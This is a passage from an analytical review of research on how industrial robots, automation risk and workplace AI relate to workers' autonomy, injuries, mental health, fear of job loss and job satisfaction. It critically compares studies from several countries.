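|---|---|---|
| Makes repetitive hand or arm movements | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Does not | −0.08 | −0.27 |
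| Does not work with a computer | −0.90 | −0.32 |
| Works with a computer | +0.14 | −0.25 |

The loss of autonomy was concentrated among people with repetitive work and people who don't use a computer. These groups also had the largest losses of competence and relatedness. This fits the pharmacy case, where the assistants had the most routine tasks and fared worst.

Nikolova and colleagues interpret working with a computer as being in control of the technology, for example by programming or overseeing the robot. They advise that giving workers computers as tools for independent work can protect autonomy. But the survey question is much broader. A payroll clerk in a car plant who works with a computer would count as protected, even though a robot has never directed their work. The result may therefore partly reflect the difference between offices and shop floors, and an employer couldn't expect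 the same benefit from giving computers to assembly-line workers.

Computer users kept their autonomy, but their work lost almost as much meaning as everyone else's. If robots made work less meaningful mainly by taking away control, computer users should have kept more of that meaning. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people get meaning more from the goal of their work than from the tasks themselves. A permanent difference between industries would produce the same pattern, because it would affect workers whether or not they used computers.

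In the 2021 survey, robots were associated with more autonomy rather than less. Workers may have learned to use the machines to their advantage. But that survey took place by telephone during the pandemic, and graduates made up 54% of the sample, compared with about 30% before. Many of these graduates had gained autonomy for reasons unrelated to robots.

### Injuries and mental health in American regions

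Robots might also affect health directly, by taking over heavy and dangerous work. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, studied this in the United States between 2005 and 2011. The federation's data don't show where the robots are within the country, so the researchers estimated exposure for each commuting zone, a group of counties that forms one local labour market. They weighted the national number of robots per worker in each industry by the share of local people who worked in that industry in 1990. A zone with many car workers in 1990 therefore has high estimated exposure even if its plants never bought a robot. The researchers used robot adoption in nine European countries as an instrument.

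Injury reports came from about 80,000 employers a year, mostly in hazardous industries. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, from an average of 7.1. The fall was concentrated in manufacturing, where injuries fell by 1.75 per 100 full-time workers, and there was no clear change in services. Growth in robots after 2005 didn't predict changes in injuries between 1996 and 2001, so the later fall did not simply continue an older trend. However, the number of injuries serious enough to keep people off work did not fall.

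The actual rise in exposure was also much smaller than one SD. It was 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, which implies about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers. Gihleb and colleagues apply this rate to all 153.5 million Americans who worked in 2011 and estimate that roughly half a million injuries were avoided. That estimate is surely too high, because most of those people worked outside manufacturing, where the study found no significant effect.

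Mental health got worse in the same areas. Adults reported an average of 3.7 days of poor mental health in the past 30, and an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots added 0.56 days, or 15%. The same increase raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5% but didn't significantly change suicides. The actual growth in robots over the period would account for about a 4% increase in days of poor mental health and a 3% increase in deaths from drug or alcohol abuse.

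Gihleb and colleagues report an average of 391 deaths from drugs and alcohol per 100,000 people, which is oddly high given that only about 800 Americans per 100,000 died of any cause each year. Their percentage result for deaths is still usable if the mistake is only in the units, but if the data include other kinds of death, it isn't a result about drugs and alcohol.

### Did these deaths happen to people who worked with robots?

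The deaths and the answers about mental health in the study come from everyone in an area, including retired people, shop assistants and the unemployed, and the data don't identify who worked with a robot. The findings therefore aren't specifically about robots' co-workers, although news reports took them that way. *Robots are driving US co-workers to substance abuse, mental health issues* (2022), for example, described people "who work alongside industrial robots" as more likely to abuse drugs or alcohol, which the study can't show.

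The rise in poor mental health is unlikely to come only from people who work near robots. Even if they made up one in twenty adults in an exposed area, which is a generous estimate, each would need about 11 extra days of poor mental health a month to account for the 0.56-day rise in the area's average.

Other people in the area had clearer reasons for distress. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) found that robots reduced employment and wages in American commuting zones, and Gihleb and colleagues found the same in their own data. The people who died may have been laid-off workers, young people who could no longer get the factory jobs their parents had, or owners of businesses that depended on a local plant. Gihleb and colleagues attribute the harm to pressure and fear in the labour market.

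O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) also compared areas of the United States and linked robots to more overdose deaths. Unlike Gihleb and colleagues, they also found more suicides in some age groups. Both studies are evidence about automation's effects on communities, which can suffer even if the people still employed in the factory are safer and no less happy than before.

The injury results reflect the workplace more directly, because employers reported injuries to their own staff. They are also rates per worker, so they can't have fallen merely because there were fewer workers.

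### Why do two studies of German workers disagree?

Germany has more robots per worker than the United States and better data on individuals. The German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed the same people repeatedly since 1984, so researchers can compare each worker's answers over time as their industry automates. Two teams did this and reached different conclusions.

Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 workers from 1994 to 2016. They measured each worker's robot exposure by their 1994 sector, so that switching sectors to avoid robots would not change it. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced the share of workers with a disability by 5% and the share in very physically demanding occupations by 4%. They found no significant effect on psychological burden, work satisfaction or life satisfaction.

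Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner, in *Are they coming for us?* (2024), found that more robots were associated with worse mental health. They traced the harm mainly to worries about job security and a lower sense of achievement at work. According to WU Vienna, where two of them work, their explanation for the lower sense of achievement is that automation weakens the connection between a person's own work and the final product. They had thought automation might instead help by relieving people of monotonous tasks.

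The studies differ in at least four ways.

| | Gihleb and colleagues | Abeliansky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Manufacturing and other industries | 14 manufacturing sectors |
| Years | 1994–2016 | 2002–2018 |
| Outcome | Psychological burden of the occupation; satisfaction with work and life | Workers' own answers about their mental health |
| Instrument | None; exposure depends on the 1994 sector or on vocational training | Yes |

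The most important difference is probably the outcome measured. Gihleb and colleagues measured psychological burden with an index that scores each occupation from 1 to 10, so a welder who becomes anxious but remains a welder keeps the same score. Their result therefore means that robots didn't move people into more stressful occupations, but it can't show whether people in the same occupation felt worse. The panel's mental health scale is based on people's answers about themselves, but it starts in 2002, too late for a study of the 1990s.

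This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because people also rate their own satisfaction with work. If robots reduced people's sense of achievement, satisfaction should presumably have fallen too. Gihleb and colleagues estimate a change of +0.02 on a 0–10 scale, with a confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.04. Taken at face value, that rules out more than a trivial fall, but such intervals tend to be too narrow when exposure varies across only a few industries. Easier physical work may have made up for the lost sense of achievement, leaving people as satisfied as before but more worried.

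The choice of sectors determines which workers are compared. If the sample includes all industries, car workers' scores are partly compared with those of shop staff and nurses. Anything else that improved factory work relative to service work over two decades could then hide some harm caused by robots. Abeliansky and colleagues compared manufacturing sectors with one another, which avoids this problem but can't detect an effect common to all of manufacturing.

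The later period includes more of the time after Germany cut benefits for the long-term unemployed in 2005. The cut made losing a job more frightening, so the same robots could have caused more worry. Neither study tested this.

The lack of an instrument could also hide harm, for instance if firms buy robots in good years, when workers are content anyway. To reduce this problem, Gihleb and colleagues also estimated exposure from the occupation a person had trained for at school, usually long before the robots arrived. With this measure, one standard deviation more exposure raised satisfaction with work by 5%. The instrument alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, although the sample was less than half the size and none of the other wellbeing results was significant.

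The negative result also calls for caution. Job worries and a lost sense of achievement can explain the effect only if nothing else influences both those feelings and mental health. But depression makes people worry more and feel that they achieve less. The evidence for these two explanations is therefore weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

The groups most affected also changed between versions of the study. In a 2019 working paper, Abeliansky and Beulmann used data from 21 manufacturing sectors up to 2014. They found the most harm among younger workers and those in middle-level occupations. In the 2024 article, the harm was greatest among workers close to retirement and those in low-skilled or routine jobs. This change suggests that the results for particular groups depend heavily on the data and the model.

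The overall effect in the working paper was small. A 10% increase in robots was associated with a fall in mental health of 0.59% of a standard deviation (SD). Doubling the number of robots takes about seven such increases, so it would lower mental health by roughly 0.04 SD. The estimate for meaningfulness across Europe is about the same size, at 0.03 SD.

### Are American workers worse off than German ones?

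Gihleb and colleagues contrast the United States, where they found harm to mental health, with Germany, where they found none. Giuntella told HealthDay (*Are Workplace Robots Bringing Mental Harm to U.S. Workers?*, 2022) that Americans fear robots because "there's a less protective labor market".

Research on jobs supports part of this. Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots displaced factory jobs in Germany, but new service jobs made up for them. Most existing factory workers stayed employed, and factory employment fell mainly because young people started their careers elsewhere. If lost jobs and wages caused the American deaths, Germany should have had fewer such deaths.

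But the study measured different things in the two countries. The American half covers deaths and bad days among everyone in an area, while the German half covers occupations and satisfaction among individual workers. The study didn't look at overdoses in German regions or follow individual American workers, so the contrast could come from the labour market, the choice of outcome, or both. Abeliansky and colleagues also found that robots made German workers worry about their jobs, so whatever protection these workers had didn't remove the fear.

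### Does easier physical work mean better work?

The most consistent benefit of robots is to physical health. Gunadi and Ryu (2021) compared American metropolitan areas and found that, where robot use increased, fewer low-skilled people reported poor health, a work disability or quitting a job for health reasons. High-skilled people saw no change. According to Gihleb and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper, a 10% increase in robots per worker was associated with about 10% fewer low-skilled people in poor health. That figure is suspiciously large, since it implies that doubling the robots would cut poor health by about half. But the direction of the result matches the lower injury rates in American factories and the lower disability rates in Germany.

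In *Just Another Cog in the Machine?* (2025), Nikolova, Anthony Lepinteur and Femke Cnossen built measures of what European workers do to test the hope that robots would free people from heavy labor for more interesting work. They found that robots reduced physically demanding work, but the remaining tasks became more routine, with less mental challenge and less contact with other people. Highly skilled and educated workers lost the most human contact.

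This would explain how robots can improve workers' physical health while slightly reducing their sense of meaning. In Karasek's terms, some heavy jobs may have become passive ones. The study isn't a fully independent check on the work on meaningfulness, because the two share data and methods, including an instrumental variable based on robot adoption in other countries.

Robots may also speed work up. Antón and colleagues (2023) compared European regions between 1995 and 2005 and found that work became more intense where robots increased, with a faster pace and more time pressure. They found no effect on the physical environment or on workers' skills and discretion. The finding on discretion conflicts with the loss of autonomy that Nikolova and colleagues report for later years. Some of the strain that researchers attribute to duller tasks may instead come from a heavier workload.

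## How much of the harm comes from fear of losing the job?

A worker may feel worse after automation because the job has changed or because it might disappear, and these problems need different remedies. An employer can improve work that has become dull by restoring some of its variety or judgement, but this may do little for people who are afraid of being replaced. Generous unemployment benefits or a promise of no layoffs might help them a lot.

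Much of the research compares people in jobs that machines could take over with people in other jobs. The first group may well be more worried about losing their jobs, but their work also tends to be repetitive, and was so long before anyone thought of automating it. A gap in wellbeing between the groups could therefore reflect fear, dull work or both, even if nothing has been automated yet.

### How harmful is job insecurity?

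There is good evidence that job insecurity in general is bad for people. *People versus Machines* (Lordan and Stringer, 2022) cites a review of 57 longitudinal studies (De Witte, Pienaar and De Cuyper, 2016), which found clear evidence that insecurity affects later mental health. It also cites research in which the threat of losing a job caused more distress than losing it.

The average effects of job insecurity on health are modest. In a German panel study by Otterbach and Sousa-Poza (2016), cited in *From Efficiency to Illness* (Vasiakina and Dudel, 2024), men with lower job security rated their satisfaction with their health 0.14 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and women rated theirs 0.08 points lower.

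Psychologists also distinguish fear of losing the job from fear of losing what is good about it, such as pay, prospects or interesting work. A radiologist with a secure job may still dread spending the next twenty years checking a machine's reports. A job guarantee wouldn't remove this fear of deskilling.

### What does an automation-risk score measure?

Most studies in this area give each occupation a score for how easily machines could do its work. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced the best-known scores, for 702 American occupations. With the help of experts, they identified three things that computers still did badly: handling objects in messy surroundings, creative thinking and dealing with people. They used an American database of job descriptions to estimate how much each occupation relied on these abilities. Occupations that relied on them less had scores closer to 1. They put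 47% of American employment at high risk, meaning a score of at least 0.7.

Other researchers measure how routine an occupation is. Lordan and Stringer use this formula from the economists David Autor and David Dorn:

routine intensity = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

A payroll clerk's job that scored 8 for routine tasks, 1 for manual tasks and 2 for abstract ones would have a routine intensity of ln(8) − ln(1) − ln(2), or about 1.4. A nurse's job with scores of 3, 4 and 6 would have a routine intensity of about −2.1. Lordan and Stringer call a job automatable if it falls in the top third of employment ranked by routine intensity. Vasiakina and Dudel use a simpler German measure, the percentage of an occupation's tasks that are routine, and count occupations above 70% as high risk.

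None of these scores can show that a particular job has changed. If a bank installs software that does half of its clerks' work, their score stays the same, because it describes bank clerks in general. The German scores are updated every three years, but each update applies to the whole occupation. A high score may even indicate work that hasn't yet been automated, since people still do the routine tasks.

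Jobs with the same title also differ a great deal. In *Displaced or depressed?*, Blasco, Rochut and Rouland (2024) used French workers' descriptions of their own jobs instead of occupational scores. They called a job automatable if it was repetitive, had a constrained pace and came with detailed instructions that left workers no discretion. About 59% of checkout assistants had such a job.

### Do people in automatable jobs feel worse?

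*The impact of automation and artificial intelligence on worker well-being* (Nazareno and Schiff, 2021) matched Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores to 5,718 US workers who took part in the General Social Survey between 2002 and 2018. The table gives the difference in each outcome, in standard deviations (SD), for a one-SD increase in automation risk.

| Outcome | No adjustment | Adjusted for worker and industry | Also adjusted for job features |
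|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Stress at work | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| General health | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

People in jobs at higher risk of automation had worse health but less stress. They were also less satisfied, but this gap almost disappeared once Nazareno and Schiff accounted for features of the job such as workload, working conditions and autonomy. Accounting for autonomy alone removed it. We would expect people who fear losing their jobs to be more stressed, and Nazareno and Schiff think the lower stress fits easier but less meaningful work better. The difference in stress shrank between 2002 and 2018. They suspect more monitoring by software caused this, although growing fear of job loss could have had the same effect.

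Vasiakina and Dudel studied 24,381 workers in Germany between 2013 and 2022. Workers in occupations at high risk of automation rated their health 0.026 points lower on a five-point scale and their satisfaction with it 0.053 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also 3.3 percentage points more likely to have taken time off sick in the past year, which 63% of the whole sample had done. They were no more likely to have seen a doctor, and no more anxious. The journal version, *From efficiency to illness* (2026), reports the same pattern.

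The anxiety result is the most relevant to fear, because it comes from a question about how often people had felt worried in the past four weeks. If the threat of automation were making people ill, more worry should have been the first sign. Vasiakina and Dudel suggest that monotonous tasks might cause muscle tension and that insecurity might contribute to moderate psychological distress, but they didn't test either explanation.

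Most of these German results come from comparing different people. Only 4.36% of the sample, or about 1,060 workers, moved between high-risk and lower-risk status. When Vasiakina and Dudel compared each worker only with themselves over time, the differences in health and sick leave were no longer statistically significant, but the difference in anxiety became significant. This gives some support to the fear explanation, but the researchers treat it with caution because so few people changed status.

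Lordan and Stringer were better able to compare the same workers over time, because they used an Australian panel with yearly interviews of the same people from 2001 to 2018. Across the whole sample, the estimated effect of being in an automatable job was +0.015 SD on mental health and +0.004 SD on life satisfaction. These estimates are precise enough that an average fall of more than about 0.03 SD is unlikely.

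Their abstract nevertheless reports a small harm in some industries, "such as manufacturing". Their main results don't fit that claim well. While in automatable jobs, people in construction, transport, retail and manufacturing had better mental health, by 0.08 to 0.17 SD, and people in retail and public administration had lower life satisfaction, by 0.11 and 0.07 SD.

Lordan and Stringer appear to misread the sign of a coefficient that partly supports the claim of harm. They treat a positive coefficient for people who left automatable jobs as a gain from leaving, but it appears to compare the automatable job with the other one, so a positive number would mean that people felt better before they left. The near-zero average is safer to rely on than the differences between industries, since a few industries out of eight can easily differ by chance.

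The Australian study is also a weak test of how much fear of job loss matters, because it includes only people who had a job in every year they were observed. That excludes many of the people with the most reason to worry. Even so, people were slightly less satisfied with their employment opportunities while they were in automatable jobs.

### Does fear explain the gaps?

Nazareno and Schiff tested this by adding people's ratings of their job security to the analysis, and the results for satisfaction, stress and health barely changed. Security mattered for all three, but people in riskier occupations felt hardly any less secure than others. Among similar workers, one SD more automation risk went with 0.03 points less security on a four-point scale, and each point of security went with 0.09 points of job satisfaction. Multiplying these gives about 0.003 points, or 5% of the 0.06-point gap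 in satisfaction. The 0.09 may be too low because it comes from a model that also adjusts for job features, but even if the true figure were three times as large, insecurity would explain only about 15% of the gap.

Gorny and Woodard (2020) reached a similar conclusion with data from the United States and several European countries. According to Rohenkohl and Clarke, the study found that accounting for fear of job loss did not change the link between automation risk and lower job satisfaction, while accounting for how meaningful people found their jobs almost removed it.

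Nazareno and Schiff also looked for workers who had reason to fear losing their jobs but whose work should not yet have changed. They compared two groups with low scores on an older measure of routine work. The first group did work such as lorry driving, which Frey and Osborne rated at high risk of automation because they expected computers to learn some non-routine tasks. The second group scored low on both measures. If fear was doing harm, the first group should have felt worse, but the researchers found no evidence that it did.

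But a lorry driver who has never heard of these forecasts has no reason to be frightened by them, and the survey didn't ask whether people knew about them. The American results therefore show that fear isn't widespread in high-risk occupations, but they leave open whether it harms the workers who feel it. In the German robot study by Abeliansky and colleagues, where robots were arriving in people's industries, worries about job security appeared to explain much of the harm.

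Fear plays a larger role in the French results. Blasco and colleagues studied 13,544 employees and found that those in automatable jobs were 3.2 percentage points more likely to have major depression or an anxiety disorder than similar workers in other jobs. They were also more likely to feel insecure, fear an unwanted move and expect to need new skills. Blasco and colleagues matched workers on past health and many other characteristics, so the gap probably doesn't just come from unhealthy people ending up in these jobs.

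But a repetitive job with a fixed pace and no latitude is close to what Karasek meant by low control, which predicts depression whether or not a machine could do the work. People in such jobs also reported more intense work. Their insecurity may cause their distress, result from it, or be another effect of having a bad job. Hampel and colleagues (2022), cited by Rohenkohl and Clarke, found that manual workers with little autonomy were more afraid of losing their jobs, which suggests that a bad job may itself make people fearful.

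### The Norwegian case for fear

Schwabe and Castellacci (2020), in *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, make the strongest claim that fear causes the harm. Using 10,051 responses from Norwegian workers between 2016 and 2019, they report in their abstract that automation led 40% of workers to fear replacement by a smart machine, and that this fear made workers less satisfied.

In the survey, 40% of respondents said yes to the question "Do you think some of your current tasks could be done by machine ..." A yes does not necessarily indicate fear, since an accountant who would love to hand over the filing would also say yes. Graduates were slightly more likely to say yes than non-graduates, perhaps because they knew more about the technology. Schwabe and Castellacci point out that people who said yes were also more worried about losing their jobs. But their estimate for satisfaction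 hardly changed when they accounted for that worry, so something other than fear of job loss may explain it.

Robots didn't cause most of the 40% either. An increase of one standard deviation in local exposure to robots raised the share saying yes by only 2.6 percentage points. Schwabe and Castellacci write that robot adoption more than doubled over the period, but their regional counts add up to about 1,000 robots in 2008 and 1,200 in 2017.

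To estimate the effect on satisfaction, the researchers used robot exposure as an instrument for workers' reported fear of losing their jobs. This works only if robots affect satisfaction through fear alone. They argue that robots were still too rare in Norway for most respondents to have worked with one. But robots were concentrated in manufacturing, where they could also have changed tasks, pay or the pace of work.

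The result is also doubtful because it is so large. In the simpler of the two models, believing that a machine could do some of one's tasks lowered satisfaction by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, or 0.9 SD. That is more than twice the difference in satisfaction between the lowest and highest income groups in the same model. A belief that 40% of workers hold, many of them probably without alarm, is unlikely to lower satisfaction that much. The instrument probably reflects other differences between industries and regions.

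Schwabe and Castellacci found the effect only among workers without a degree, and suggested that these workers would have more trouble finding another job. That is plausible, but the estimate for graduates is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect.

### How common is the fear, and does it match the threat?

The level of fear depends heavily on how the question is worded. Rohenkohl and Clarke report that 35% of workers in a large European survey were moderately or greatly concerned that digital technology would soon replace all or part of their main job. In a survey of 16 countries, an average of 30% feared losing their job to machines within five years, and 18% did in Britain. About 40% of American workers in another study thought they were more likely than not to lose a job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. These figures date from 2021 and 2022, before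 ChatGPT and similar tools came into wide use, so they are a poor guide to fear of AI now.

These fears match the threat only loosely. Yam and colleagues (2022) found that workers in the United States and parts of Asia felt insecure because of robots even in industries that didn't use them. Robots also made German factory workers worry, although most of those already employed kept a job. Still, Nazareno and Schiff cite evidence that job insecurity in general predicts later job loss, perhaps because workers know things about their own employer that a score for their whole occupation leaves out.

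Fear may also have some useful effects. Blasco and colleagues report that, in an international survey, workers who feared replacement were more likely to plan training outside work.

### How could a study separate fear from changed work?

One way to estimate this is to compare people who use the same new technology but differ in job security. Suppose an insurer installs claims software in one office but not in a similar one. Each office has some staff with guaranteed jobs and some whose contracts end within the year. The invented figures below are changes in job satisfaction on a ten-point scale.

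| Staff | Office with software | Office without | Effect of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed jobs | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Contracts ending soon | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The guaranteed staff have little reason to fear dismissal, so their fall of 0.2 points would mostly reflect the changed work. The extra fall of 0.3 points among the other staff would be the estimated effect of insecurity. This holds only if the software changes both groups' tasks in the same way. If managers give temporary staff the dullest of the new tasks, some of the 0.3 points will come from duller work, not fear. The guaranteed staff may also worry about losing the interesting parts of their jobs, which would make the changed work look more harmful than it is.

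Germany's civil servants could have provided a similar comparison. Some do routine work but have little reason to fear losing their jobs, because they are very hard to dismiss. Vasiakina and Dudel left civil servants out because different employment rules apply to them.

Timing can also help separate the effects of fear from those of changed tasks, because fear can begin when a company announces new software, but tasks change only when staff start using it. Researchers could survey workers before the announcement, between the announcement and installation, and some months after installation to see when wellbeing falls. If it falls before the software arrives, using the software can't be the cause. A later fall is harder to interpret, because working with the software may also convince people that it could replace them.

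## Has AI changed job satisfaction or mental health across whole workforces?

Automation-risk scores are forecasts, so they are a poor guide to how people feel once a technology has reached their workplace. Researchers can now study this more directly for AI, using several large surveys that cover both people's wellbeing and the systems they work with. These surveys include people who never use AI, so they are a useful check on studies of a single firm or of keen early users. Their main weakness is timing, since the longest study ends in 2020 and the best survey of individual use dates from 2023, when few people worked with AI.

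### German workers from 2000 to 2020

In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, the same yearly interviews used in research on robots. They found no sizeable harm to workers' wellbeing or mental health. If anything, health and satisfaction with health improved among workers exposed to AI, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding.

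Giuntella and colleagues mainly used an event study, which repeats a difference-in-differences comparison for every year. The researchers choose a base year from before the technology spread, then calculate how much the gap between exposed and unexposed workers in each other year differs from the gap in the base year. The early years serve as a test, because if the gap was already shrinking in 2005, AI can't be the reason, and the later estimates become suspect too. They found no such early change.

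*Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. The model compared each of about 16,000 people with themselves in other years, with 2009 as the base year. The researchers expected any effect to appear after 2015, because AI was rare in Germany until then. About 2% of German firms used it before 2016, 6% in 2019 and 10% in 2021.

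### Why did the earlier version find a fall in satisfaction?

The 2023 version reached a gloomier conclusion from the same panel. The table shows how exposed workers changed after 2015, relative to unexposed workers.

| Outcome | Change | In SD | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | −0.073 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Job satisfaction (0–10) | −0.105 | −0.05 | Yes |
| Worry about job security (three levels) | +0.028 | +0.04 | Yes |
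| Worry about own finances (three levels) | +0.024 | +0.03 | Yes |
| Mental health score (average about 50) | +0.104 | +0.01 | No |
| Frequency of anxiety (five levels) | −0.018 | −0.02 | No |
| Ever diagnosed with depression | +0.3 percentage points | +0.01 | No |

The two versions give similar results for mental health, and the confidence interval is narrow enough to make an average fall of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely.

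Their results on satisfaction differ less than their abstracts suggest, since few people would call a fall of 0.05 SD sizeable. But the measure of exposure also matters. The 2023 score came from workers' answers to questions the panel asked in 2020 about how often they used automatic systems that process speech, images or text, evaluate information or gather knowledge. The questions avoided the term AI because many people don't know what counts as AI. Giuntella and colleagues calculated how common weekly use was in each broad occupation and classed occupations above the median as exposed. This score showed a slight fall in satisfaction after 2015, while the measure of occupational exposure in the published article showed no sizeable fall.

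Workers' own reports are closer to actual use, but even the 2023 version did not compare users with non-users. Everyone in an occupation got the same score. Each person was assigned the first occupation the panel had recorded for them, so that people who changed jobs because of AI would not change groups. By this measure, 62% of the sample was exposed when no more than a tenth of firms used AI. If only one in six exposed workers used AI and the others felt no effect, users' job satisfaction would have had to fall by about 0.6 points to produce the average fall of 0.105.

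There are also reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. As in the robot study by Gihleb and colleagues, the margins of error are probably too narrow, in this case because exposure varied only between a few dozen occupations. The satisfaction results were already close to the threshold for significance.

The date is another problem, because Germany introduced a national minimum wage in January 2015, which raised pay in low-paid jobs, especially in the East. Cleaners and kitchen helpers were among the workers least exposed to AI. If the pay rise made them happier with their jobs, exposed workers would seem to have become less satisfied even if nothing had changed for them. The estimated fall in job satisfaction was in fact three times as large in the East (0.21 points) as in the West (0.07 points), although the difference could be due to chance.

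Neither version can show how AI affects people at the start of their careers, a group many people now worry about. The 2023 sample included only people who had started work before 2000, and their average age over the study was 46.

### Finnish employees in 2023

The Finnish survey addresses the question more directly because employees reported their own use of AI. Bryson and colleagues analysed answers from 5,742 employees, 71% of those invited. In an initial comparison, employees who worked with AI were 0.134 points more satisfied on the five-point scale than those whose workplaces didn't use it. Employees who didn't use AI themselves but whose workplaces did were 0.098 points more satisfied than those in workplaces without it.

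Most of this difference came from who uses AI, as users were more often managers, professionals and graduates in computing. After Bryson and colleagues accounted for occupation, education, health, industry and other characteristics, the difference for users fell to 0.053 points and was no longer statistically significant.

With the same controls, however, users scored 0.12 SD higher on work engagement than people in workplaces without AI. The few who said it was "totally true" that AI was essential to their work scored 0.36 SD higher than non-users. A demanding new tool might excite people without making them more satisfied with their pay, hours or boss.

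But the result for ordinary users disappeared (−0.002 points) when the researchers also accounted for opportunities to develop at work, relations with colleagues and support from supervisors. The result for the most intensive users fell by about half but remained significant. One explanation is that good employers both support their staff and give them AI. Another is that AI gives people more chances to develop, in which case the extra controls removed part of a real benefit. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

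### How large an effect could the Finnish survey miss?

Bryson and colleagues warn that their study may have had too little statistical power to detect a link between AI and job satisfaction. Only 585 respondents worked with AI, and only 99 said it was totally essential. The study's standard errors can be used to estimate how serious this limitation is.

A common rule is that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. For AI users, the standard error for job satisfaction was 0.045 points, and 2.8 × 0.045 = 0.126. One SD of job satisfaction was 0.84 points, so the smallest effect the survey could reliably detect was 0.126 / 0.84 = 0.15 SD. The last column of the table shows the range of differences compatible with the data, based on the 95% confidence interval.

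| Group | Respondents | Smallest effect reliably detected | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with AI | 585 | 0.15 SD | −0.04 to +0.17 SD |
| Workplace uses AI, employee doesn't | 1,224 | 0.10 SD | −0.04 to +0.10 SD |
| AI totally essential to the work | 99 | 0.27 SD | −0.02 to +0.35 SD |

The survey could therefore easily have missed a difference about three times the size of the German estimate. But the ranges leave room for AI users to be more satisfied on average by a fairly large amount, and hardly any room for them to be less satisfied, so "no link with satisfaction" is a slightly misleading summary.

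This applies to the difference between users and similar non-users, which may partly reflect who takes up AI. There were also only 99 intensive users, probably too few to show whether some of them did badly.

### Did Finns become more afraid of replacement?

In 2018, 7.9% of Finnish employees saw a threat that technology would replace their work. The share was 7.8% in 2023, though the survey's move online may have affected the comparison. The 2023 share was 15.5% among people who worked with AI, 13.0% among those who only had it in their workplace, and 5.4% among those whose workplace didn't use it. AI may have caused the extra fear, or it may have arrived first in jobs that people already thought were easy to replace.

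Fear seemed to matter more for satisfaction than AI did. Among people who worked with AI, those who saw a threat were 0.34 SD less satisfied than those who didn't. In workplaces without AI, the gap was 0.21 SD.

Bryson and colleagues also used official records to track the 2018 survey respondents. Those who feared replacement were no more likely than similar workers to change occupation, return to education or lose their jobs between 2019 and 2023, except that unemployment differed in 2020, during the pandemic. This is weak evidence that the fears were mistaken, because only about 300 respondents had them and most of the follow-up took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

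The researchers suggest that strong unions, high trust and generous benefits may have softened AI's effects in Finland. That is plausible, but the study has no other country to compare Finland with.

### British workers: AI software, trackers and robots

The British survey looks much worse for AI, at least in the headlines. It was part of the Pissarides Review (2025), a three-year research programme led by the economist Christopher Pissarides. Magdalena Soffia and colleagues asked employees how often they interacted with four kinds of technology at work and measured their quality of life.

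Accounts of the survey give different sample sizes. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Does technology use impact UK workers' quality of life?* (2024) gives nearly 5,000 workers, the Pissarides Review over 5,000, and HR Reporter's *Why some tech has negative outcomes for employee wellbeing* over 6,000. *To help or hinder?*, a follow-up by the same team (Zhou, Leiva-Granados and colleagues), analysed data from 4,853 employees. The larger numbers probably include people whose answers the researchers couldn't use, so "about 5,000" is the safest description.

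The accounts also seem to conflict on whether AI is good for workers, because the survey measured two separate things. These were health-related quality of life and whether, in recent years, technology had improved or worsened 18 aspects of people's jobs, such as pay, workload and the use of their own ideas. The table separates the results for frequent users of each kind of technology.

| Technology | Job aspects that users more often said had improved | Job aspects that users more often said had worsened | Quality of life |
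|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Use of own ideas, say in decisions, career prospects, regular hours, communication, choice of workplace, pay | Risk of losing the job | Lower |
| Wearables and trackers | Pay, regular hours, fair evaluation, career prospects | Risk of losing the job, repetition, workload, safety, antisocial hours, monitoring | Lower |
| Robots and automated tools | Pay, career prospects, fair evaluation, regular hours | Risk of losing the job | Lower |

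AI software was associated with better jobs that felt less secure. Trackers had the most drawbacks. Robots resembled AI software, but the survey gave little support to the common claim that they reduce repetitive work or make work safer. According to Athletech News' *Fitness Wearables, AI Linked to Reduced Employee Wellness*, even moderate exposure to robots was associated with lower quality of life, while for AI software and trackers the association appeared with frequent use.

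By contrast, people who often used laptops, smartphones and messaging tools had a higher quality of life than those who never did. The Pissarides Review suggests that newer technologies may also become linked to a higher quality of life as people get used to them, but says that testing this requires following workers over time.

The categories are too broad to show that any particular device is to blame. HR Reporter lists what each one included. "Wearables" included CCTV cameras and proximity cards as well as smartwatches, so Athletech News was wrong to treat the result as being about fitness trackers. "Robotics" included 3D printers and smart whiteboards. AI software included speech recognition and biometrics, but also programming and data analysis software, which many people would not call AI.

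The quality-of-life questionnaire, EQ-5D-3L, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Only the last concerns mental health, and none concerns job satisfaction or burnout. A warehouse worker with a bad back who carries a scanner would lower the average score of tracker users even if the scanner did no harm. The link between laptops and good health was strongest among professionals and managers, so some of the contrast between old and new technology may reflect differences between offices and other workplaces.

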